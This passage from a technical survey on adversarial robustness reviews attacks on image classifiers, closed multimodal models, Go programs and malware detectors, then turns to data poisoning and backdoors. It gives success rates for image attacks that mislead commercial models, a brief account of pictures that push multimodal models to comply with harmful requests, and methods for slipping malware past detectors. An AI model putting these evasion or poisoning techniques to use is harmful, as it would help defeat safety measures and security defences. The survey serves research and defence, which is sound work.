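To test the distinction, they trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seeds and each about 95% accurate. They took 20 pictures of one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to a chosen wrong class. They applied the change to either the pixels or the representation at one of four layers. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the ones they were built for, or slightly less well. Changes to a representation succeeded much less often on other networks. Some changes at layer 1 did partly transfer, possibly because the networks' representations have not diverged much so close to the pixels. Larger changes made the attacks stronger on the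 original network but did not help them transfer.

The limit on how much any one number could change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit is about eight times the usual 8/255, so the test is weak evidence about changes too faint to see. It does support the distinction between the two places an attacker can intervene. Gupta and colleagues report the same pattern in language models, where attacks written as text can transfer but changes to a model's internal numbers mostly do not.

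Many attacks target a model's representation but change only the input. Sabour and colleagues, for example, altered an image's pixels so that its representation copied that of a guide picture. Such changes can transfer to other models. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they used open encoders to develop an attack on Amazon's Titan.

The proof shows that attacks can transfer between networks without matching representations, but it assumes that the networks compute the same function. Separately trained networks agree on most normal pictures, but nothing in their training forces them to agree on attacked ones. We still need shared features and shared geometry to explain why they so often agree on attacked pictures too.

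### Altered pictures shown to closed models

Multimodal language models accept pictures as well as text, and the companies behind the leading ones keep the weights secret. In 2026 three groups tested whether pictures altered using open image encoders also mislead these closed models. Their nearly identical tests paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated target picture, and the attack altered the photograph to try to make a model describe it as if it showed the target. No pixel value could change by more than 16/255, twice the usual limit. The closed model then described the altured photograph and the target in one sentence each, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as success.

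The table gives success rates from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the newest models, marked with an asterisk, in August 2026.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna* | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra* | 59.6% |
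| GPT-5.6 Sol* | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5* | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash* | 81.2% |

The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to mislead than their predecessors, but the newest Gemini model was not. Success rates depend heavily on the attack. On GPT-5.4, the best attacks in the three papers reached 44.5%, 60.8% and 67.2%, while two methods from 2025 succeeded at most 1% of the time. A model that resists today's attacks may still be vulnerable to better ones. The near-zero rates of the weak methods also show that unrelated pictures rarely reach a rating of 0.5 by chance.

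A rating of 0.5 is nevertheless a loose standard. The judge's instructions reserve ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or lack details, and ratings of 0.8 or more for closely related descriptions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, report how their success rates fall as the standard rises:

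| Model | Rating of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% |

On most of these models, well over half of the attacks that count as successes under looser standards fail the strictest one shown. The altered picture often made the model name the target's subject, but much less often made it give a closely matching description. The figures for the looser standards are the relevant ones for an attacker who wants a model to mistake one object for another.

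*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on three models with and without a reasoning mode, and found that reasoning made little difference. With reasoning on, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, so the model then reasons from false evidence.

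Cleaning the pictures helped a little more. Jia and colleagues tried six standard cleaning methods on 100 pictures for each of six closed models. On average, the attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time without cleaning, 80.3% after JPEG compression, and 58.7% after the most effective method, a program trained to remove adversarial changes.

These results fit the idea that image encoders trained on similar material learn similar features, but they can't confirm it because the companies don't disclose how they made their encoders. If a company started from an openly available encoder, its closed model and the attacker's model would not be separately trained.

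### A weakness shared by Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest program with public weights. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends on the number of positions it examines per move, called visits.

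Researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights, and it could only make legal moves. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

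The adversary wins with the same pattern each time, getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo could save the ring but doesn't defend it until too late. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues traced the error to a particular place in the network by comparing a ring with a nearly identical position in which one stone broke the ring. The network's representations of the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few groups of units differed strongly. When KataGo's developer later trained the network on ring positions, the same units changed in much the same way as when the ring was broken.

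Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and its predictions are often wrong for another program. People adapt more easily, and one member of the team, a Go expert, learned the pattern from the attacker's games and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without help from a computer. The same player won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the pattern to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

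These programs receive different inputs, which matters for the claim that learned features are harder to manipulate. KataGo's network receives hand-designed features of the board, such as a map of the stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder, a common forced sequence. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo follow the basic design of AlphaZero, which lacks these features, so they probably work from little more than the positions of the stones. If so, the ring pattern defeats programs both with and without hand-designed inputs.

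### Attempts to train the weakness away

Go should be a favourable setting for defending against adversarial attacks, because a player has a limited choice of moves, playing well does not conflict with being hard to exploit, and the ring pattern is easy to explain to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program.

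KataGo's developer had introduced one of them in December 2022. A small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, started from positions where an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games even at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues then found attacks on networks with over twice as much of this training. One of these attacks, which did not use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where recapturing was illegal because it would repeat an earlier position.

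KataGo's network has a hand-designed input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. The network had the information it needed but failed to use it properly.

As another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained further against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games, but it did not have the same success against the next attacker.

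Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A transformer might not learn the same rule. They trained one on games it played against itself until it reached the level of top human players. The original attacker, built against the convolutional KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and a version with further training won far more.

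| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

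The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won almost every game at that setting against the undefended KataGo. But training the new attacker still took less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent, and training the final attacker of the nine rounds took only 26%.

The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause of the shared weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. An opponent with the same strength and habits may never try the ring. The programs would then share a gap in their experience rather than a non-robust feature, which is a fragile pattern they had all learned. But the gap can't be the whole explanation, because the defended networks trained on many rings and still lost to rings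 with a different shape or a different group inside. The networks' representations did not generalise smoothly across these differences, which human players barely notice.

### Weaknesses that do not carry over

Even versions of one network can have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested their Go attackers on copies of KataGo saved at different stages of training. An attacker that beat the final network also beat a copy saved about a quarter of the way through, but did poorly against a much earlier one. An attacker trained against the earliest copy did not do well against the later two.

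Transfer also depends on which models an attack is built on. When Yuan and colleagues used one open encoder instead of three, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on a Claude model and 14% on a Gemini model. The number of networks made no clear difference in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but their networks had the same architecture and training data. An attack fitted to one encoder probably relies partly on features that differently trained encoders lack, and fitting it to several encoders at once favours the features they share.

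Some models share fewer weaknesses with the open encoders than others. The attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded on 87.1% of pictures with the open model GLM-4.6V but only 28.0% with Gemma 3. The 28.0% may overstate how well the attack transfers to Gemma 3, because weak attacks that almost never worked on other models succeeded on it 9% to 16% of the time.

Transfer can also depend on what the attacker wants the model to do. Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why two earlier studies had failed to transfer pictures designed to make multimodal models comply with harmful requests. An attacker can make a model misdescribe a picture just by misleading its image encoder, but to make it comply with a request, the attacker has to steer the language model through the encoder's output. Gupta and colleagues argue that this output affects the language model much as a change to its internal representation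 would. In their tests, such pictures did transfer between models that represented pictures similarly enough at the point where the language model receives them.

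## Do learned features resist manipulation better than hand-designed ones?

Attackers have manipulated learned features in photographs and in Go, but those attacks don't show whether hand-designed features would have resisted them better. The most direct comparisons of the two are on Windows malware, where Deep Instinct claimed an advantage for learned features.

As with malicious PDFs, an attacker can make large changes to a program as long as it still runs. Attackers can change plenty, because Windows ignores some parts of an executable file and never loads others. A detector that examines the file without running it may still use those parts.

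### From raw bytes to a verdict

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, which became the standard network for detecting malware from raw bytes. The researchers wanted to avoid hand-designed features partly because malware often breaks the rules of the file format, which makes features laborious to extract. The extraction code would also need constant maintenance as malware authors changed their methods.

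MalConv takes in up to about two million bytes. A byte's numerical value means little by itself, since the same value can be a letter in one place and part of an instruction in another. The network therefore replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with a list of eight numbers that it learns in training. It then cuts the file into windows of 500 bytes, about 4,200 of them for a file of the maximum size, and applies 128 filters to each window. If a(k, t) is the output of filter k on window t, the representation keeps only the largest output of each filter:

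h(k) = max over t of a(k, t)

The final layers turn these 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malicious.

Taking the maximum suits the file format because a programmer can rearrange most of an executable without changing what it does, so a pattern should count wherever it occurs. But Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* that at most 128 of the 4,200 windows can affect the verdict, and that the representation doesn't record where in the file they were.

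Suppose the network has only two filters, h(1), which responds to code typical of malware, and h(2), which responds to content typical of ordinary software. It calls a file malicious if the score 2 · h(1) − 3 · h(2) is positive. A malicious file with h(1) = 1.5 and h(2) = 0.5 scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If someone adds a harmless window that raises h(2) to 1.2, the score falls to 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the network no longer calls the file malicious, even though h(1) hasn't changed.

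The training files affect what the filters respond to. In earlier work, members of the same team had taken their benign files from a clean installation of Windows, as most researchers did. The resulting models learned to recognise files from Microsoft rather than benign files, and failed on files from other sources. Raff and colleagues therefore trained MalConv on 400,000 files from an antivirus company.

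Even with better data, the network still relied partly on meaningless parts of a file. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) divided MalConv's score among the bytes of each file, much as heatmaps do for the pixels of a picture, and found that the network gave weight to locations known to be useless for detection. Suciu and colleagues found that 79% of the maxima in 200 malicious files came from windows in the first half megabyte, although 45% of the files were longer than that.

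### Small changes to a file

Three groups attacked MalConv in 2018 by adding bytes that have no effect when the program runs and using the network's gradient to choose the bytes' values. The groups were Suciu and colleagues; Kreuk, Barak and colleagues, in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*; and Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*. Each group trained its own copy of the network or used a public one.

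| Study | Files in the data set | Bytes added | Malicious files that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreuk and colleagues | about 18,000 | 500 to 999 | 99% |
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | about 13,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Suciu and colleagues, small set | about 8,600 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Suciu and colleagues, public set | 1.1 million | 10,000 | 33% |
| Suciu and colleagues, full set | 16.3 million | 10,000 | 71% |

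Even 10,000 bytes is less than 1% of the network's input. Random bytes had almost no effect in Kolosnjaji and colleagues' tests and none in Suciu and colleagues' tests, just as random noise does little harm to image classifiers. Kreuk and colleagues found that their added bytes worked equally well when moved to another part of the file, as one would expect from a representation that doesn't record position. Bytes made for one file also worked in 75% of cases when inserted into another.

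The rates vary too much to give a single figure for MalConv's weakness. The 99% comes from a detector trained on a small data set whose malicious files lacked their headers, so it may have been unusually easy to fool. When Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, none of their files escaped detection. Their own attack took a single gradient step, so the 1% on the small set does not show that a small training set makes a detector safe. The 71% is the most worrying, because a simple attack achieved it against a detector trained on 12.5 million files, which suggests that more training data did not remove the weakness.

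Kolosnjaji and colleagues concluded that a network will not find information that is hard to manipulate by itself. Someone has to supply suitable training examples or specify which bytes an attacker can change.

### Engineered features under the same attacks

The usual hand-designed alternative is the feature set of EMBER, a public dataset describing about a million Windows files. A program extracts 2,381 numbers from each file that describe its header, its sections, the functions it imports and exports, its readable text, and how often each byte value occurs. The standard classifier for these features uses gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects errors left by the trees before it.

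Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, compared these trees with MalConv and with a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. All the models were trained on EMBER's files. They were first tested on unaltered files, at a threshold that flagged one benign file in a thousand. The trees caught 96% of the malware, MalConv 92%, and two versions of the deeper network 93% and 95%. Learned features therefore did not improve detection here, although they had brought a large gain on ImageNet.

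They then used the networks' gradients to attack them. Altering about 2% of the deeper network's input got many malicious files past it, but the same altered files had no effect on the trees. This comparison favours the trees because the attacker had built the files to evade a different detector, so Demetrio and colleagues also attacked every detector directly, with up to 3,000 queries per file. Attacks that searched for byte values to evade detection still failed against the trees, but at least one of them clearly reduced detection by the networks.

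One attack, which copied content from harmless programs into the malicious file, did work on both the trees and MalConv. It failed against the deeper network because the copied content mostly lay beyond the first 100 kilobytes. The study used only 104 malicious files, but its explanation is plausible. Altering a few thousand bytes barely changes a histogram of the whole file and leaves the list of imported functions unchanged, whereas adding a large amount of harmless content changes many features at once.

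Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested a different kind of attack, which rewrites a program's instructions without changing what the program does. They used it first on MalConv and then on a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on EMBER features, with header information removed from both detectors. The table gives the share of malicious files detected.

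| Attack aimed at | Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | MalConv | 80.1% | 38.2% |
| MalConv | forest on EMBER features | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| Forest | MalConv | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Forest | forest on EMBER features | 60.1% | 46.3% |

The forest held up well against files made to fool MalConv but lost almost a quarter of its detections when the attack targeted it. MalConv lost more than half. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the attack could use MalConv's gradient, while the forest has no gradient, so the attacker could only observe its scores. The lower two rows also cover only the third of the malicious files that the attack program could process, and the forest missed 40% of those even before the attack.

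Direct attacks on EMBER features have become routine. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that attack programs trained against an EMBER classifier lowered its scores efficiently. Most of the ten leading antivirus products tested resisted the altered files, but some other products were highly vulnerable.

### Thirty detectors compared

Most of these studies trained their detectors on different files and attacked them in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. For *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same 600,000 files. They attacked the detectors with 5,000 malicious programs, using up to 500 queries per file and changes that ranged from a few bytes to several megabytes. They then plotted the share of malicious files still detected against the size of the change. The robustness score is the area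 under that curve, scaled so that a detector that caught everything would score 1.

The table also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. All the training files date from 2017 or earlier, and the newer files date from 2019 to 2022.

| Detector | Input | F1, same period | F1, newer files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
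| BBDnn | first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | first 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | first 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | file drawn as a grey picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

On files from the training period, all five detectors performed about equally well. The engineered features held up best on newer files and under attack, while most of the networks trained on raw bytes were far less robust. The networks' features were evidently tied more closely to the software of one period, so they are shortcuts, like the background in a bird photograph.

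BBDnn, the deeper network that Demetrio and colleagues had attacked, is the exception. Its score nearly matches that of the trees, probably because it ignores everything after the first 100 kilobytes and so misses much of what an attacker adds, rather than because its features are hard to change. When Demetrio and colleagues used the gradient to choose a few kilobytes inside that range, the network failed often. EXE-Bench used no gradient attacks, so BBDnn's score of 0.79 measures resistance to a weaker attacker.

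BBDnn also weakens Eli David's argument for Deep Instinct that a network resists manipulation because it reads every byte. In this benchmark, the most robust raw-byte network read the least of each file. Reading more bytes may give an attacker more to use.

The benchmark's networks are all convolutional. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how researchers have since moved to transformers for raw bytes. These newer detectors may behave differently. The benchmark also did not include Deep Instinct's own product.

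### A neural network misled by added text

A commercial case from 2019 shows that extracting features first does not make a system safe. Cylance, an antivirus company, sold a detector in which a neural network judged features extracted from each file. In a project that took about a week, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that the detector relied heavily on text strings and had a strong bias towards one computer game. They added a fixed list of strings to malicious files and changed nothing else. This got all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 past the detector, along with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

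The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, reports a success rate of about 85% for the bypass. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. At either rate, an unskilled attacker could have used the bypass on any program.

Cylance had a fix within days. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model so that no group of features could dominate, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The last step is the most relevant here because it treats the choice of features as the fault. Text is a reasonable feature for telling programs apart, but anybody can add text to a file. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features, though it based this on the failures of neural networks in other fields, not on tests of the repaired product.

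One of the researchers suspected that the same approach could work against Deep Instinct's products, though with different strings. The article reports no test of this.

### Features chosen because they are hard to change

EMBER's designers chose features that help to identify malware. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) asked what happens if an expert instead chooses features that are hard to change. They assumed an attacker who can alter a finished program freely but doesn't have its source code. Such an attacker can easily add sections or text, but will struggle to remove a function that the program imports. The researchers picked 40 features on this basis. Some are signs of tampering, such as a missing signature. Others, such as the number of imported functions, are hard to reduce.

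They trained the same kinds of classifier on these 40 features and on EMBER's, then ran eight attacks on each of 200 malicious files that the classifier had detected. Robustness here is the share of those files for which all eight attacks failed to evade the classifier. Detection is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

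| Classifier | Expert features: AUC | Expert features: robustness | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a file the label of the most similar training files, failed on every file with the first set of features but resisted the attacks on 93.5% of files with the second. People designed both sets, and the classifier and the attacks were the same, but the second set was harder for an attacker to manipulate.

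The gain in robustness came with lower accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which lost 1.6 percentage points of AUC and gained 17.5 points of robustness. In a product that scans millions of benign files, a small loss of AUC can mean many more false alarms, and the study doesn't report detection at a fixed false alarm rate.

Gimenez and colleagues also selected features without relying on an expert. They compared the EMBER features of 1,033 malware examples before and after alteration, and discarded every feature whose value had decreased in any example. A random forest trained on the remaining features reached an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack succeeded on any of the 200 files. Features based on bytes and text proved fragile under this test, which fits what happened to Cylance.

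These robustness figures warrant some caution. With 200 files, the gap between 98.5% and 100% is three files, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. Each attack was limited to 60 seconds. The examples used to select features apparently came from the same family of attacks as the test, so an attacker with a new method could do better.

### Detectors that can only become more suspicious

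Gimenez and colleagues also studied monotonic detectors, which come with a proof. Suppose the allowed changes can raise a file's features but never lower them, and suppose the classifier's malware score never falls when a feature rises. If φ(P) is the list of features of a program P, and an attacker turns P into P′, then

φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′))

where f is the classifier's score. If P scored above the alarm threshold, so does P′. The size of the change doesn't matter, whereas guarantees for images normally cover only changes within a small budget.

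The first condition rules out many common features. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a certain value, an attacker who can only add bytes can't lower that count, but can lower the proportion from 10% to 5% by adding 1,000 other bytes. EMBER contains many histograms that record proportions like this. Making the classifier monotonic therefore doesn't help by itself. Boosted trees using EMBER features had a robustness of 73.5% with the constraint and 75.0% without it.

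The second condition makes detection less accurate because the classifier can't use anything in a file as evidence that the file is harmless. An ordinary classifier can lower a file's score when it contains something typical of reputable software, but a monotonic one can't, since an attacker could add the same thing. On the 40 expert features, the constraint made the detectors fully robust but cut the AUC of the boosted trees from 92.3% to 76.2% and that of the neural network from 89.9% to 69.0%.

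In the two-filter version of MalConv, adding a new window can raise h(1) or h(2) but can't lower either, so the learned features already meet the first condition for that kind of change. The attack works only because h(2) has a negative weight. Without that weight, no added window could make the file look safer, but the detector would also lose everything it had learned about ordinary software.

Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that any detector robust to a set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitable features. This is because a robust detector's output is itself a feature that an attacker can't lower. It is hard to find such features without knowing the robust detector beforehand.

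Their system, ERDALT, is designed to learn them. A first layer forms weighted sums of EMBER features, and training pushes it towards sums that none of the example attacks lowers. A monotonic network then classifies the result. If an attacker swaps one call to Windows for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so the layer can use the sum. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary network. Learning can therefore produce features that are hard to manipulate, if the training data include examples of what an attacker can do.

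Randomised smoothing can also provide a guarantee. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no sufficiently small change to the input can overturn it. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) applied this to EMBER features in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*. They divided the features into groups of about 50, erased a random fifth of the groups in each of 50 copies, and added noise to some of the rest. They report that the smoothed classifier resisted automatically rewritten malware better than an unprotected one.

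But the guarantee covers only limited changes to the features, and malware authors don't have to keep their changes small. Ponte and colleagues included 24 detectors with similar certified designs, all based on raw bytes. The best scored 0.62 for robustness, far below the boosted trees, and every certified version of MalConv scored below the original's 0.18. The certified detectors were too slow to attack directly, so their scores come from files made to fool other detectors and may be too high.

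### Do attacks on networks also fool HOG?

HOG, a hand-designed image feature, uses coarse histograms of edge directions, which might filter out a faint perturbation. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They used FGSM and PGD to perturb pictures against VGG16, a convolutional network, and then gave those pictures to classifiers based on HOG.

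FGSM with a perturbation budget of 4/255 cut the accuracy of the HOG classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% in relative terms, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. The same attack cut AlexNet's accuracy from 90% to 77%, a relative fall of 14.4%. Hsain and colleagues concluded that feature engineering provides no defence.

But they measured accuracy on the pictures used to train the classifiers. Some classifiers memorise their training pictures, and any small change to a picture can then remove the advantage that memorising gave them. The study also reports accuracy on held-out pictures, from the cross-validation used to tune the classifiers, which can be used to check for memorisation. The table uses one HOG setting. For AlexNet, the first column shows accuracy on the test set.

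| Classifier | New pictures, unaltered | Training pictures, unaltered | Training pictures, attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG, nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 44% |
| HOG, decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 41% |
| HOG, kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 58% |
| HOG, linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 35% |
| AlexNet | 84% | 90% | 77% | 14% |

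The nearest-neighbour classifier did better on attacked training pictures than on new, unaltered ones. The kernel machine, a nonlinear classifier, did almost as well on the attacked pictures as on the new ones. Most of their apparent losses could come from no longer recognising pictures they had memorised, so the kernel machine's headline figure of 59.1% is weak evidence about the effect of attacks.

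The linear classifier is the useful case because it memorised almost nothing, yet its accuracy still fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. This drop of 14.6 percentage points is close to AlexNet's 13, but it is more than twice as large in relative terms because the linear classifier started with much lower accuracy. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, and counting only accuracy above that, the linear classifier lost 46% and AlexNet 16%. However, a classifier that is wrong more often than right probably has many pictures close to its decision boundary, where almost any disturbance would change the answer.

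FGSM did more harm than PGD to every HOG classifier, and to AlexNet as well. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD fits itself too closely to VGG16. HOG may instead be reacting to the amount of disturbance, because FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget and PGD often doesn't. A test with random noise of the same size would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

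The linear classifier's loss shows that HOG does not filter out such perturbations, but it does not establish that HOG is more fragile than a learned representation, particularly since nobody in this study designed an attack for HOG itself.

### The origin of a feature and the cost of changing it

A simple model helps to explain why engineered features did well on malware and not on photographs. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of features, changing feature i by one unit costs the attacker cᵢ, and the attacker can spend C in total. The cost might be working time, or the risk of breaking the program. The best plan is to spend everything on the feature that gives the most effect for its price:

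largest shift = C · max(|wᵢ| / cᵢ)

Suppose a feature based on imported functions has a weight of 2 and takes 50 units of effort to change by one unit, while a feature based on text has a weight of 0.5 and takes 1 unit of effort. With C = 10, the attacker can shift the score by 0.4 through the imports or by 5 through the text, so the text feature makes the detector easy to fool even though it has the lower weight.

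This formula does not depend on whether a person or a network came up with the feature. The measurements are consistent with this. With the same classifier, two hand-designed feature sets gave robustness of 0% and 93.5%, and in EXE-Bench, networks that learned from the same raw files scored from 0.01 to 0.79. These differences within each kind of feature are as large as the typical gap between the two kinds.

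Whether a feature is learned or hand-designed still matters indirectly, because an expert designer can know which features an attacker could easily change. The loss in ordinary training contains no term for cᵢ, and labelled files show only which features go with malware. An expert can leave out the features that are easy to change, although Cylance's case shows that experts don't always do so. A learning algorithm can get the same knowledge from examples of attacks, at least for attacks that somebody has already tried.

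An attacker who edits a photograph file can change every pixel equally easily. HOG computes all its features from those pixels, so its designers had no input that was hard to change. An executable file does contain such input, because the malicious program needs some of the file's contents to work.

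## Changing learned features through the training data

An attacker can add examples to a model's training data instead of changing the model's inputs. Researchers call this poisoning. A deep network learns its features from its training examples, so anyone who supplies some of them has some influence over the features. For a language model trained on public web text, that includes anyone who can publish a web page.

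Poisoning can have three effects. It can plant a trigger, which is a pattern that makes the model misbehave whenever the pattern appears. It can cause an error on one input that the attacker chose in advance. Or it can lower the model's quality in general. The amount of data an attacker needs differs greatly among the three.

### Planting a trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker trains the network for a customer and so controls the whole training process. The resulting network matched the best available accuracy on the customer's training and validation examples but failed on inputs the attacker had chosen. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor because the test examples don't contain the trigger.

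The bird classifier can show how a trigger gets its weight. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of landbirds on land, each with a small mark in the corner and the label "waterbird". Let t be 1 if the mark is present and 0 otherwise. The readout becomes

ln [p(waterbird) / p(landbird)] = 2.20 s + 2.94 b + w t

For a landbird on land, shape and background together contribute −5.14, so the mark changes the answer once w exceeds 5.14. If p is the predicted probability of a waterbird and η is the learning rate, each picture labelled "waterbird" raises w by η(1 − p)t, and each picture labelled "landbird" lowers it by ηpt. Clean pictures have t = 0, so they don't change w. With η = 0.05 and the other two weights held fixed, w reaches 5.14 after about 120 marked pictures, whether the training set also has ten thousand clean pictures or ten million.

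The weights in a real network aren't this separate, and training on clean data can indirectly disturb a planted feature. But the example shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data.

### Correct labels and colliding representations

Someone who checked the labels would notice a landbird labelled "waterbird". *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), another early paper, introduced an attack that needs no wrong labels. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. They take a picture of a frog, the base, and search for a slightly different picture x whose representation is close to the aeroplane's:

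minimise ‖h(x) − h(target)‖² + β · ‖x − base‖²

The second part, weighted by β, keeps x looking like a frog, so a person labels it correctly. Sabour and colleagues copied representations in much the same way, but they showed the altered picture to a network that was already trained. Here the altered picture goes into the training set, and the attacker never alters the aeroplane photograph.

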